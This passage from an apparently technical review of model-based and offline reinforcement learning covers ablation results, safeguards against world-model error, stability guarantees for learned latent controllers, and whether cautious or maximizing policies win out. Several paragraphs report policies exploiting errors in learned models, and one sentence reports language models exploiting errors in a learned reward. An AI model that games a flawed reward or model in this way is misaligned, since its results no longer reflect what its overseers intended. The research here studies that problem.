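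On 33 data sets it was roughly competitive with the leading cautious methods, and it had the best average score on seven. It was generally stronger where the recorded behaviour was poor and weaker where the data covered only a narrow range of reasonably good behaviour. In one set of maze tasks it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best cautious method that uses a model. The next table shows how its average score on 12 simulated walking and running data sets varied when the team changed one setting at a time.

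| Change to NEUBAY | Average score |
|:---|---:|
| None | 80.1 |
| 20 models instead of 100 | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| Small uncertainty penalty (0.2) | 80.4 |
| Medium penalty (1) | 73.1 |
| Large penalty (5) | 57.4 |
| Slightly earlier cut-off of imagined runs (0.999) | 69.6 |
| Much earlier cut-off (0.9) | 22.5 |

A small penalty did not lower the average score, but its effect varied widely between data sets. On one data set for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

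In the last two rows, shorter imagined runs made results worse, which seems to contradict the usual advice and the simulation lemma. NEUBAY stops a run when the models' predictions differ too much, which at the best setting typically leaves runs of 64 to 512 steps in the longer tasks. When a run stops sooner, the agent still optimizes over the same horizon, but a learned estimate of future reward replaces the steps the model would have predicted. Without a penalty, those estimates were far too high. The right length of a run therefore depends on whether the world model or the value estimate is less reliable. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation*, cutting runs off adaptively while training the world model improved long predictions but made no clear difference to the final policy.

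Replanning also limits the damage, since an agent that checks the real state after every action can't follow a false prediction for long. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead, takes one action and plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns were close. According to the paper, the short horizon and the replanning probably explain this, but it did not test them separately.

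Each of these safeguards has to be tuned, because it can be too strict or too loose. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that a filter on imagined experience discards useful practice if it is too strict and admits states the model can't predict if it is too loose. Li's team chose $\lambda$ by trying several values on the true dynamics, and Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per data set on real performance. An agent without access to the real environment would have to guess these settings.

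*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models that were first trained on fixed data and then trained further against a learned reward. More conservative initial training, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, could make the model later exploit errors in that reward more.

### When a learned model is good enough to stabilize a system

For feedback control, a model's accuracy matters most on the motions that grow. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, give conditions under which a controller designed on a learned model is certain to stabilize the real system. They consider a linear system whose full state the controller can measure. The learner compresses that state into a few numbers, called the latent state, and learns how they evolve. The guarantee holds under these main conditions:

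- The latent state has room for every mode that does not die out by itself.
- Training compares the real trajectory with one reconstructed from the latent prediction, over a sufficiently long stretch of time.
- The controller minimizes the H-infinity gain of the latent loop, within a limit on its size.

World models trained without reconstruction can fail completely. A model trained only to predict its own latent state can reach the lowest possible error by leaving out the unstable mode, because what remains is easy to predict. No controller that sees only this latent state can stabilize the system, however long the training trajectories were. Reconstructing a single step isn't enough either. Lutkus and colleagues construct two-state systems for which every controller that stabilizes the learned model fails on the real system.

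The test used a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections, balanced upright, with 40 state variables and one unstable bending mode. With reconstruction, a controller based on the learned model brought the arm upright from a severe bend. Without it, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. In a linear version of the task, none of the controllers worked when training covered 10 steps or fewer, and 39 of 40 worked at 40 steps. One of five variants without reconstruction still usually found the unstable mode, so failure without it is not inevitable.

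The theorem requires a robust controller, but an ordinary linear-quadratic controller designed on the same latent models performed just as well in almost every case. On this plant, designing for robustness to model error mattered far less than whether the model included the mode that could make the arm fall.

### Would selection favour hedged policies?

Li and colleagues argue that a policy needs to avoid poorly modeled situations, and Kieto's unanchored policies all collapsed. In both cases, tests outside the learned model eliminated the policies that exploited its errors. This gives some support to the view that policies that hedge will win out, but the experiments give little support to the broader claim that selection generally favours simple, cautious rules over maximization.

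Selection can only act on failures that occur during testing. Suppose a hedged policy scores 95 on every run, while a maximizing policy usually scores 100 but scores zero one time in ten. The hedged policy has the higher average, 95 to 90. Yet in a trial of ten runs, the maximizing policy has a 35 percent chance of never failing and so looking better. If it fails only one time in a hundred, its average is 99 and it is the better policy by this measure, even if a failure does harm that the score leaves out.

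Policies selected for winning real games are not always cautious, either. Kieto's final policy spread its heroes thinly over the map and lost 3.3 heroes for each opponent it killed. Heroes in its world model died less than half as often as they should have, and the policy took more risks in fights than the real game warranted. It still won by wearing down towers, which the model represented fairly well.

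The evidence that simpler controllers are more robust is no stronger. Engineers have other reasons for preferring simple controllers, and the high-scoring *ControlHarbor* programs were fragile even though they contained no neural networks. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would give maximizing agents and simple hedged rules the same data, keep whichever perform better in practice, and repeat this over many rounds while conditions change.

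Defenders of maximization can reply, more basically, that hedging and maximizing are compatible. In the linear-quadratic case, a worst-case controller exactly optimizes a risk-averse objective under the nominal model. The same holds informally in these experiments. Li's cautious robot came from an ordinary optimizer that maximized reward minus a penalty, so if selection favours that robot, it still favours a maximizer. Ni and colleagues describe such penalties as a soft form of worst-case optimization.

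A maximizer may not need a different score if it knows how reliable each estimate is. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose one plan has an estimate of 4 with error variance 4, and another has an estimate of 3 with error variance 0.25. Dividing each estimate by $1+\sigma^2$ gives expected values of 0.8 and 2.4, so an agent that maximizes expected value picks the second plan, despite its lower estimate. This is a simplified version of NEUBAY's approach. It depends on the agent knowing where its model is unreliable, and an ensemble can assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction if all its members share the same mistake.

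Better models also reduce the need to hedge against model error. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for four robot policies. For policies that almost always failed, the baseline models predicted success rates around 9 points too high because they generated successful grasps where the real ones failed. The improved model removed most of this bias and cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1. But the policies in this test had not trained inside the model, so training had not pushed them to exploit its remaining errors. Kieto's repaired model gives stronger evidence because training against it led the policy to win more real games.

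### Where the analogy breaks down

The control limits assume a fixed plant, fixed sensors and a controller that must handle whatever inputs arrive. An AI agent can often change some of these conditions.

Most importantly, an agent with a learned model may be able to collect more data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the best attitude to uncertainty depends on whether it can. If so, the agent should lean towards optimism, because trying a poorly understood option either works well or corrects the model. An agent that must learn from a fixed record should be pessimistic, even though this means giving up options that may be good.

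Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The recorded data show that one pays out half the time and include nothing about the other. A sufficiently cautious agent always plays the known machine and wins about 50 times in 100. Suppose that every payout rate for the other machine is equally likely. An agent that tries it ten times and then keeps whichever machine looks better wins about 60 times in 100 on average, and still wins about 45 times if the unknown machine never pays. Caution does worse on average here because the agent can recover from its mistakes. A controller can't experiment this way on an aircraft that diverges in a fraction of a second.

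Agents can also switch between optimism and pessimism, so that no single degree of caution has to suit every state. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recorded data to train policies ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, then chooses among them state by state once the agent can act in its real environment.

An agent may be able to add a sensor, ask a person, or pick a goal that needs less precise control, and it might do so in the middle of a task. Control engineers make such changes between designs, as with the rear-steered bicycle. The bounds still apply to each arrangement the agent settles on.

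Bode's integral is relevant when an agent has to hold something steady against disturbances it can't foresee, using sensors and actuators with limited speed, as a robot does when it balances. Many tasks have no fixed feedback loop. An agent that writes a report or chooses an investment does not suppress a steady stream of disturbances at known frequencies, so there is no $S(j\omega)$ to integrate and no conserved area. The optimizer's curse still applies to such an agent in full, because it only requires choosing the best-looking of many uncertain options.
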